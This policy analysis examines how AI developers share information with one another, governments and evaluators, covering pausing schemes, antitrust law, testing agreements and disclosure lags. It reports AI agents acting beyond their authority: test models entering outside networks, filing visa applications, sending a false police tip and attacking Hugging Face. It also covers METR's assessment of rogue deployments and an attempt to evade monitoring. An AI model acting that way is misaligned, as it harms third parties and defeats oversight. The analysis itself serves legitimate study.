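A direct test could give each player a random level of capability and then randomly assign pairs to see both levels, only their own or neither. For two hostile teams in one version of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the risk of disaster is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both are public. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference by counting disasters would take about 450 races in each of those two conditions, or 1,800 people in total. The human experiment had 173 races in total.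 At its rates of pay, paying participants in the larger study would cost at most £12,600. The study would need fewer people if it measured how much safety each player chose instead of counting disasters.

The experimenters would also have to change the race itself. A setback should harm both players, since otherwise neither has a reason to care about the other's precautions. A small lead should raise the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. The experimenters should vary the size of that effect between groups, because in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model, public information becomes the safer condition when luck matters enough. Showing some players their rival's moves two or three rounds late would test the effect of delayed disclosure.

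The experimenters could study joint risk assessment by giving the two players different evidence about the danger and asking each to estimate its probability before and after they talk. Some pairs could exchange only claims, while others could exchange results that the experimenters had verified. Paying players for accurate probabilities as well as for winning would show how much the incentive to win leads them to misstate the risk.

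Exercise designers could run the same crisis with capabilities disclosed in half the sessions and hidden in the rest, and have the outcomes judged by people who don't know which sessions had disclosure. They would need many more sessions of a single scenario than they have run so far. Even if RAND had devoted all 52 of its sessions to one such comparison, it could reliably have detected only a difference as large as 30% versus 70% in how often players chose to race. Detecting a difference of 40% versus 60% would take about 95 sessions with disclosure and 95 without.

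## What developers tell one another and agree on

The leading American AI developers warn one another about security threats, and two of them have tested each other's released models. In September 2026, three of them were planning a body to set common safety standards. As far as outsiders know, the developers don't use any of these channels to share training plans, release dates or forecasts of when AGI will arrive. They have also promised to slow down or to help a rival, but most of these promises apply only if some event occurs or if competitors do the same.

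### Warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws that attackers could exploit, threats to frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Sharing is voluntary. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that the Forum has published very little about how it works. Outsiders don't know how often members report, how quickly, or whether they report on models still in training. Developers outside the Forum, including the Chinese ones, are not part of the agreement.

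Members of an agreement to share dangerous findings can learn from a rival's silence only if they know how reliably that rival reports. Suppose one member thinks there is a 30% chance that another has found a dangerous capability, and then hears nothing. If the other member reports 90% of such findings, the chance falls to 4%. If it reports only 20% of them, the chance is still 26%. Such an agreement therefore helps a joint risk assessment much more if someone can check that members keep to it.

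### Testing each other's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It found that o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In its tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes.

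Each company learned how its models did on tests it had not designed, which can expose problems that its own tests miss. But both tested only models that the public could already use, a limitation that Felstead also points out, so they learned almost nothing about what the other had in development. Because the tests also mostly measured how the models behaved, not how close they were to automating research, the exercise could hardly have changed either company's timeline.

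### A finding from unreleased models

In December 2026 the same two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses don't affect the American government's newer standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had reported the problem to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

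They didn't disclose their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries, when each learned of the other's finding, or whether they compared results before going to the government. Other companies received some of the information. *Giganții AI avertizează în privința unei ”probleme grave*, a Romanian news report, describes a statement in which eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, backed the government's advice to change encryption but gave no details. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he knew of a serious problem but couldn't yet explain it fully.

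Even so, both companies now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They could agree on this without agreeing when AGI will arrive, because both had seen the weakness and expected other laboratories to find it too. A drawback of the announcement is that rivals now know that a search for such weaknesses can succeed, and that two leading developers have models capable of it.

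### The planned standards authority

On 15 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that he compared this to airlines helping one another with safety. The talks appeared to be about safety measures, not an agreement to slow development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. Newsbeast's *Συναγερμός για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news report, notes that the three companies had not published a joint text or announced whether they would exchange test results or adopt binding rules.

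The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the three companies' plan. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). By early December there were no reports that it had opened.

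Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted a body with federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The fullest account is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. It adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed new oversight, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

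SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and specify what developers must do to meet their existing safety promises. Its planners hadn't decided whether it would test models itself, or how to divide that work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body. They were considering Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano as scientific advisers, though they hadn't yet approached everyone on their list.

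Common tests could settle some of the disagreement about what current models can do, but none of the reported plans would require developers to show one another the results or reveal what they will train next. The first round of assessments would also exclude Meta and many developers of open models. SAFA would set the thresholds for which models need assessing, and some people in the industry worry that it could shut out smaller competitors.

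The companies modelled SAFA on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, but the comparison overstates SAFA's authority. The law requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. Stan notes that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers, and without a law requiring membership, a developer that disliked its rules could presumably leave.

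A separate agreement has firmer dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have signed a voluntary accord with the White House and agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. A committee of each company's board will review compliance. The agreement could do part of SAFA's job sooner, but it gives rivals no obvious way to see each other's results.

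Agreements with more general wording attract companies more easily. On 4 December executives from six technology companies attended a Buckingham Palace reception launching the Dumfries House Principles, under which developers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles aren't designed to shape future regulation. A company that expects AGI in two years and one that expects it in thirty could both sign them, because they set no deadlines.

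### Promises that rest on a forecast

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

To apply this, OpenAI would have to estimate a rival's chance of success, and much of the evidence would be in the rival's unreleased models and plans. A rival that wanted OpenAI to stop competing would have a reason to exaggerate its chances. OpenAI would also be judging its own obligation, and could keep competing if it estimated the rival's chance at 45%.

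The trigger is especially unclear when rivals are close. Suppose OpenAI gives both Anthropic and itself a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Anthropic would pass the two-year test, but OpenAI would have no reason to think that Anthropic will get there first. The case is realistic, since the heads of both companies have said that extremely powerful AI is at most about two years away. Felstead observes that the main problem is that OpenAI never set any criteria, rather than that it might change them later.

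OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its main early backer, also depended on AGI. Microsoft's licence originally covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board had the right to decide when AGI had arrived. OpenAI could therefore gain by declaring it early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the declaration. In October 2025 the companies announced that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. In April 2026 they announced that OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would now continue until 2030, whatever progress OpenAI's technology makes.

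A fixed date lets companies with different timelines sign the same contract without agreeing on what AGI is. This works for dividing revenue but less well for safety, because a precaution due in 2030 is too late if the danger comes in 2028 and may be wasted if it comes in 2045.

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic must therefore judge how capable its rivals' systems are before it can decide what the policy requires.

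Released models are a poor guide to a developer's lead over its rivals. Suppose Anthropic's best internal model is four months ahead of anything a rival has released, but the rival has an internal model five months ahead of its own released one. Anthropic would appear to have a four-month lead when it was actually a month behind, and might pause because it thought it had time. Overestimating the rival would also be dangerous, because Anthropic might keep going when it had time to stop.

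If every developer adopted the same rule, better information wouldn't always make a pause more likely. At most one developer can have a significant lead over all the others, so in a close race none of them would have to pause. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model with public capabilities, the danger is also greatest when the leading teams are close. The motive for the rule is reasonable, since a developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to someone less careful. But it means developers in a close race need an agreement with one another before their individual policies will slow them down.

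### Paying only when the danger arrives

Partners with very different timelines can still make such an agreement if the costly part depends on what happens. Suppose a safety measure costs each developer 5 units. If dangerous AI arrives, the measure is worth 20 units because it cuts the chance of losing 100 units by 20 percentage points. Otherwise, it is worth nothing. Developer A puts the chance of arrival at 50%, and developer B puts it at 10%.

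| | Developer A (50%) | Developer B (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit of paying now | 10 | 2 |
| The same, minus the cost of 5 | 5 | −3 |
| Benefit of paying if the AI has arrived | 20 | 20 |
| The same, minus the cost of 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Value today of a promise to pay on arrival | 7.5 | 1.5 |

Anyone who put the chance of arrival below 25% would refuse to pay now, as B does. But both developers gain from promising to pay on arrival. B still thinks it will probably never have to pay, and A doesn't need to change B's mind.

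*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a scheme in which developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails a test, its developer stops training and deploying it and notifies the others. All of them then pause work on similar models, restrict access to any they have already released, and hold back related research papers. They resume once they have analysed the problem and met agreed safety thresholds.

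Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that AGI laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This agreement is encouraging, but the question didn't define "sufficiently dangerous", and developers would have to decide what it means before they could keep a promise to pause.

#### Disputes over the trigger

Alaga and Schuett call the danger threshold one of the most important parts of their scheme and one of the hardest to define. They want it high because a pause is disruptive, but it also has to cover every model that could do severe harm. They leave open where to set the threshold and which models count as "similar".

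The developers' disagreement about timelines can return when they choose the trigger. Each developer loses 5 units in a false alarm and gets no benefit. In the example, B gains nothing from the agreement if the trigger would go off in a third of the cases in which dangerous AI hadn't arrived, while A would gain even if it went off in all of them. A will therefore want a sensitive trigger and B a strict one, and they may argue about the test much as they would have argued about the forecast.

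#### Capabilities that nobody reports

A trigger is also useless if the developer that reaches it doesn't report it. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that their scheme would rely on goodwill by default. They suggest protecting whistleblowers, or giving an auditor or industry body the right to read documents and interview staff. Evaluators embedded in a company could serve the same purpose.

A developer that reports a failed test has to stop work on what may be its best model, and it reveals to rivals that the capability is within reach. If A thinks there is less than a two-thirds chance that the trigger will work when dangerous AI arrives, it would rather adopt the measure now. It may have to do so alone, since B still won't adopt it.

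#### Too little time

The table assumes that the measure is as useful when it arrives as it would have been in advance. But developers may need months to improve security, train staff or agree on how to verify a pause. Suppose they need three months, and the measure loses value in proportion to the share of takeoff that has passed by then.

If takeoff lasts 18 months, the measure keeps 83% of its value and A still prefers to wait. If takeoff lasts eight months, it keeps only 63%, and A would rather pay at once. If takeoff lasts four months, the measure is worth only the 5 units it costs, so neither developer gains from the promise. Two partners could therefore expect dangerous AI to arrive at the same time and still reject the agreement because they disagree about how long takeoff will last.

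Preparation can help here, and B doesn't have to expect dangerous AI soon to find it worthwhile. With an eight-month takeoff, B would pay up to 0.75 units now to have the measure ready when it arrives. A would pay up to 2.5, because a promise with the measure ready is worth 7.5 to it, and its best alternative, paying for the whole measure now, is worth 5. They could share the cost of building the monitoring system or rehearsing a pause, with A paying most of it, and leave the expensive part until the trigger.

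### What antitrust law allows

Developers that agree to slow down together may break American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that under the *per se* standard, courts normally condemn some agreements between competitors outright, including those that fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

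A joint pause looks like a restriction of output. Felstead assesses the four versions that Alaga and Schuett describe:

| Form of pause | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to notify one another and pause | Considerable; a court may find it illegal *per se* |
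| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs with the same auditor, which tells all of them to pause if one model fails | Still present, but with a better argument for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation requires the pause | None from complying |

A voluntary pause carries the least legal risk for a company but gives its rivals the least assurance. A contract would give them more, but the law may prohibit it. Only a legal requirement avoids both problems, and it needs a government willing to impose it. The difference between acting alone and acting by agreement also affects OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI could stop competing on its own initiative, but Felstead notes that assisting a rival would presumably need the rival's consent, and a court might treat the deal as an unlawful restriction of output.

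Felstead lists sharing competitively sensitive information as a separate concern. A developer's next training run or release date would be a more obvious example of such information than a testing method. The information that is easiest to share lawfully is therefore often about risk, but the models of pacing suggest that rivals also need to know one another's intentions.

It is hard to tell how much antitrust law keeps developers from cooperating. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on safety cooperation in 2024, and Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of a lawsuit can discourage it. Federal agencies, state attorneys-general and private parties can all sue, so reassurance from one may not be enough. But a company that would rather keep its results secret can also use the law as an excuse. Lehane said in September 2026 that OpenAI didn't need an antitrust waiver for its talks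 with Anthropic and Google. He may well be right about common safety standards, but Felstead could still be right to warn about agreements to pause.

Felstead proposes that Congress create protections for safety cooperation, modelled on existing laws for information sharing and joint research, and that regulators explain what they will allow. One possible model is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge certain joint research and organisations that develop standards under the rule of reason. Felstead suggests that a mutual auditor might count as a standards organisation. SAFA would have a stronger claim to that status if it only wrote tests than if it also told its members when to stop training.

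Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrower exemption that, according to Asianet Newsable, would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. They reportedly attached it to the annual defence bill. Kitson (2026) wrote in September, in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, that AI legislation had little chance of passing before the end of the year. As reported, the exemption would protect warnings about threats but not an agreement on how fast to develop AI.

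Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for exemptions. He thought the companies were asking for barriers against new competitors, and said this "sure sounds like moat digging", NDTV Profit reports. His concern is reasonable even if the companies sincerely fear their own technology, because a rule that only three developers can afford to follow might both reduce the danger and protect those three from competition.

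### The calls for pacing in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party.

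As in the earlier example, the signatories wanted to prepare now and leave most of the burden for later. That probably helps explain how so many people from rival companies could sign.

Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone. This claim is too strong for short pauses, because Altman said that OpenAI had paused its own training after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face that month. It is more plausible for a slowdown of a year or more, during which a developer could lose its customers and investors.

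Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that the industry should slow down. He proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators permanent access to AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The first is the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. It would let others see more of what Anthropic is doing, but it doesn't require Anthropic to train its models more slowly.

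Other company leaders replied within days. Altman supported the proposal for outside evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis called it the right path but said the details "need working through", and pointed to his own July proposal for a standards body, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination and argued that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. According to Kitson, President Trump dismissed the warnings of an existential threat as fabrications.

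These replies are weaker evidence of the companies' intentions than their tone suggests, because a developer that says it would slow down if everyone else did may never have to do so. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that all its rivals will agree, it should expect at most a 5% chance of having to keep its promise. Zuckerberg's refusal lowers that chance further, and so do doubts about China, which Axios lists among the main obstacles to a slowdown.

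The conditional statements could still help if several developers would rather slow down together but each doubts that the others will. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, two firms can keep racing for this reason. To change a rival's expectations, though, a developer would have to specify which competitors need to join, how much it would slow down, and who would verify it. None of the reported replies did so, and the talks that Lehane described three days after the essay apparently didn't cover the pace of development. A promise to slow down if two named rivals did the same would be better evidence of what a developer intends, because those rivals might accept.

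## What developers tell governments and outside evaluators, and how late

Developers show governments and outside evaluators things they don't show one another, including models they haven't released. Most of this access is voluntary. The laws that require disclosure mainly cover serious accidents and released models, and they reveal little about a developer's plans. In 2026, several organisations learned up to five months late that AI systems under test had been on their websites or inside their networks, largely because the developers hadn't noticed either.

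### Testing by the American government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency, tests models before developers release them. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with CAISI since 2024 and had renegotiated their agreements, so five developers had agreements in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Meta was not among them.

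By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure what the underlying model can do, including things the public version would refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

This gives the government information about the capabilities of developers' internal models. But the announcement mentions no deadline for submitting a model and no duty to reveal training plans. If a developer uses a new model internally for five months before release and gives it to CAISI one month before release, the government learns about the model's capabilities four months after the developer's staff do.

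CAISI can't insist on more, because the agreements are voluntary and Congress hasn't given the centre permanent legal standing. The government has other, stronger powers. OECD's *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government restricted access to the company's most advanced models as a precaution, despite no reported harm, and that Anthropic disabled them for all users. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A developer in that position has some reason to worry about how the government will use a frightening test result.

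CAISI has also become less open. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump's preferred term for AI. In August, Congress began asking why the center's reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped appearing. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials told AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior officials would move there.

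Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Either could happen, but CAISI has already stopped publishing its findings, so only the tested company and American officials can use them. Rival developers and foreign governments can no longer include them in their own estimates.

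The White House has a separate voluntary framework for testing how well advanced models can hack. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had finalised it by early August, weeks after AI agents had breached several companies. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so a developer outside the framework couldn't know which results would alarm the government.

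### What Britain receives

The UK AI Security Institute, founded after the first AI safety summit in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and the risk of misuse. American developers give it some models before release. AP puts the budget of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, even though nearly all the companies are in the United States.

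No British law requires developers to hand over their models. In October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a *Telegraph* report that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release, then dropped the request. The two companies and the White House did not immediately comment.

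If the report is accurate, a British risk assessment could have become less well informed even if the models, the tests and Britain's relations with the developers had all stayed the same. Officials who saw fewer new models might also have concluded that progress had slowed. Assessors need to know which models they haven't seen, and a voluntary agreement doesn't guarantee them that information.

### Laws that require disclosure

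The European Union has the broadest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act also requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ training operations. The Commission can therefore learn of a large training run before it ends, but not what the developer hopes the model will be able to do. The Act's duties apply to models that developers place on the EU market, so they largely don't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research in California.

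California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The state has no right to test the models and doesn't learn what the developer will train next.

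California also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law but sets the ordinary deadline at 72 hours.

These incident rules have a high threshold. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, though it also covers a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The EU defines a serious incident by harms such as death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If an AI system filled in a government form without permission, that would probably not count as an incident under either law, even though it might show that the developer's monitoring had failed.

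Reporting duties, including the EU's, begin only when a company knows what happened, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out. A developer can therefore take ten weeks to find an incident, report it two days later, and still meet even New York's deadline.

### The White House accord and the order to report

Trump called the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 "morally binding", but AP noted in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies that signed it. As reported, the accord covers controls and audits, but it doesn't appear to require any company to tell the government what its unreleased models can do or when it will train the next one.

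The administration took a harder line on incidents after Anthropic told officials on 9 October that its models had used government websites without authorisation. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had created five days earlier, declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and observed that it named no penalties or means of enforcement.

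The force's plans suggest that the legal duty did not yet exist. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that its head, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting requirements. One question in its charter, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, is whether the law should require laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. The force had started work by mid-October, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), and its recommendations are due in February 2027.

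A company would still be unwise to ignore the statement, because the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior Pentagon official help lead the force, and their agencies can create difficulties for a company without a new law. But the charter reportedly lists only things that have gone wrong, so a developer that trained a far more capable model without any accident would have nothing to report.

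### METR's pilot with four companies

A voluntary exercise run by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, gave the widest look any outsider has had at several companies' internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, whereas most of METR's earlier published partnerships had involved one company at a time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside the leading companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on its own without people's knowledge or permission.

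Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model produces while working through a problem). The companies also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress had been. METR combined this with its own tests and the results of an exercise at Anthropic in which an embedded tester tried to get past the company's monitoring.

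METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that in February and March 2026 internal agents plausibly had all three for starting small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make one that would survive determined efforts to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

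Four rival companies contributed to a joint risk assessment by METR without showing one another their models. METR wrote a private report for each company, each company decided which of its secrets METR could publish, and METR then wrote one public report on the industry. The companies could comment on a late draft but had no right to block publication.

A company could also remove or anonymise any private information about itself, and METR noted this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says the companies withheld nothing important to those conclusions, except where the report states otherwise. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a specific note.

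A company could also leave without public mention at any time before it approved the release of private information. If six companies had started and the two with the weakest monitoring had left, the report would have named only the other four, and readers could not have known that the sample was unusually good. There is no sign that this happened, but a government using the report to judge the whole industry should allow for the possibility.

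METR says that it needs good relations with the companies and that this affected which redactions it contested. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR's *Featured Research* adds that it takes no payment for this work, though companies provide access and free use of their models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the pilot the most rigorous independent assessment yet of catastrophic risk from AI development, which may well be true because there were few comparable assessments.

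METR had the information much earlier than its readers, as the public report came out on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment window closed. On METR's fastest trend, the length of task that AI can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024. If that pace held, new models could by 19 May handle tasks about 1.65 times as long as the models METR had examined could.

### Evaluators who stay

A permanent evaluator inside the company, like the one Anthropic promised in September 2026 and Altman pledged to match, could shorten that delay. The evaluator could see a new model when staff first use it, whereas a government tester may have to wait until shortly before release. The evaluator might also learn about training plans, which neither the American testing agreements nor the state laws require developers to share.

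METR's November report on Anthropic suggests how quickly outside evaluators could inform the public, since it disclosed an acceleration in October within about five weeks. But because Anthropic redacted parts of the report, METR learned more than its readers did.

Anyone who wants rivals to trust a slowdown has to decide what an evaluator may tell those rivals. In the lagged version of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, restraint depends on how soon a rival can detect a secret speed-up. An evaluator who notices one but can't disclose it does not shorten that delay. A narrow right to disclose might be enough, such as permission to announce whether a developer is keeping to an agreed limit on training without revealing how it trains its models.

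The pledges also don't prevent companies from changing their minds. AP points out that the companies can limit an evaluation firm's access or drop the firm. They are most likely to want to do so when the firm has found something embarrassing. If contracts required companies to announce when they ended or restricted access, outsiders could at least learn something from that decision.

| Channel | Unreleased models | Plans | Can the recipient compel disclosure? |
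|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Those the developer submits | None required | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Those the developer submits | None required | No |
| EU AI Act | Mostly those intended for the EU market | Notice of training above a compute threshold | Yes |
| California law | Summaries of risk from internal use | None required | Yes |
| White House accord | No reported duty | No reported duty | No |
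| METR's pilot | Each company's most capable | Past trends in progress, with no reported duty to share plans | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Potentially all | Potentially | Only if the contract says so |

### How late the incidents of 2026 became known

Incidents provide the most precise dates for disclosure lags, because each happens at a particular time and affects somebody outside the company. The dates below come mainly from the developers and the organisations involved. Where an account gives only a month, the last column shows the possible range.

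| Incident | When it happened | Developer found it | Affected party knew | Developer's public account | Days until affected party knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models under test enter the systems of three organisations | Earliest in April | 24 July | Notices sent 27 July | 30 July | 88–117 for the earliest |
| One visa application to the US State Department by an Anthropic model | May | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | 130–160 |
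| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | – | 10 September | – | 84 |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, independently | 21 July | 5 at most |
| False tip to Philadelphia police by an Anthropic model | 18 July | Late September | 5–9 October | 9 October | 79–83 |
| Nineteen more visa applications | August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | 38–68 |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked it. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company did not work out until four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face knew about the damage before OpenAI did, but it could not have known what the attack implied about OpenAI's models.

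OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that staff began the review on 23 July, two days after the announcement, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. They went through 141,006 test runs and identified all three incidents by the next day. After the weekend, Anthropic notified the three organisations and Irregular, the contractor whose test environment was involved. The two organisations it managed to reach at first had not detected anything.

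The response was quick, but the problem had gone unnoticed since April. The July search was also incomplete. Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts and reported a fourth incident on 9 September.

The October disclosures were slower. Anthropic found the incidents in late September, according to the Super Intelligence Force, and contacted the State Department on 8 October, at least eight days later. A department official said that the department had processed none of the 20 applications and that its systems had not been breached. Philadelphia's police called a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the false tip unacceptable, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The dates the police gave put the delay closer to twelve weeks.

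Anthropic did not detect the tip for at least 65 days, and then took another five to 18 days to notify the police. Even if a 72-hour deadline had applied from detection and Anthropic had met it, the police would have waited more than two months.

### What the delays did to other people's estimates

METR and CAISI were assessing the danger from AI in the spring without knowing about the April incidents. METR's pilot covered February and March, so earlier notice of the incidents would not have changed its finding for those months, but it would have given readers in May a reason to take METR's warning about the coming months more seriously. Anthropic's own assessment was also out of date, and the company kept running tests in an environment it wrongly believed was cut off from the internet.

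The White House had the July disclosures before it finalised its testing framework, but it did not know about the visa applications or the false tip either then or when it agreed the September accord. Anthropic signed the accord at about the time it was discovering these incidents, and the published accounts don't make clear which came first. Officials were relying on companies to police themselves without some of the best evidence on how well one of them was doing so.

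For 84 days, Australia did not know about the Medicare incident, which involved one of its own public services. During that time, it could not have checked the Medicare portal for a known problem, warned other agencies to look for similar activity, or included the incident in any estimate of its exposure to foreign AI systems.

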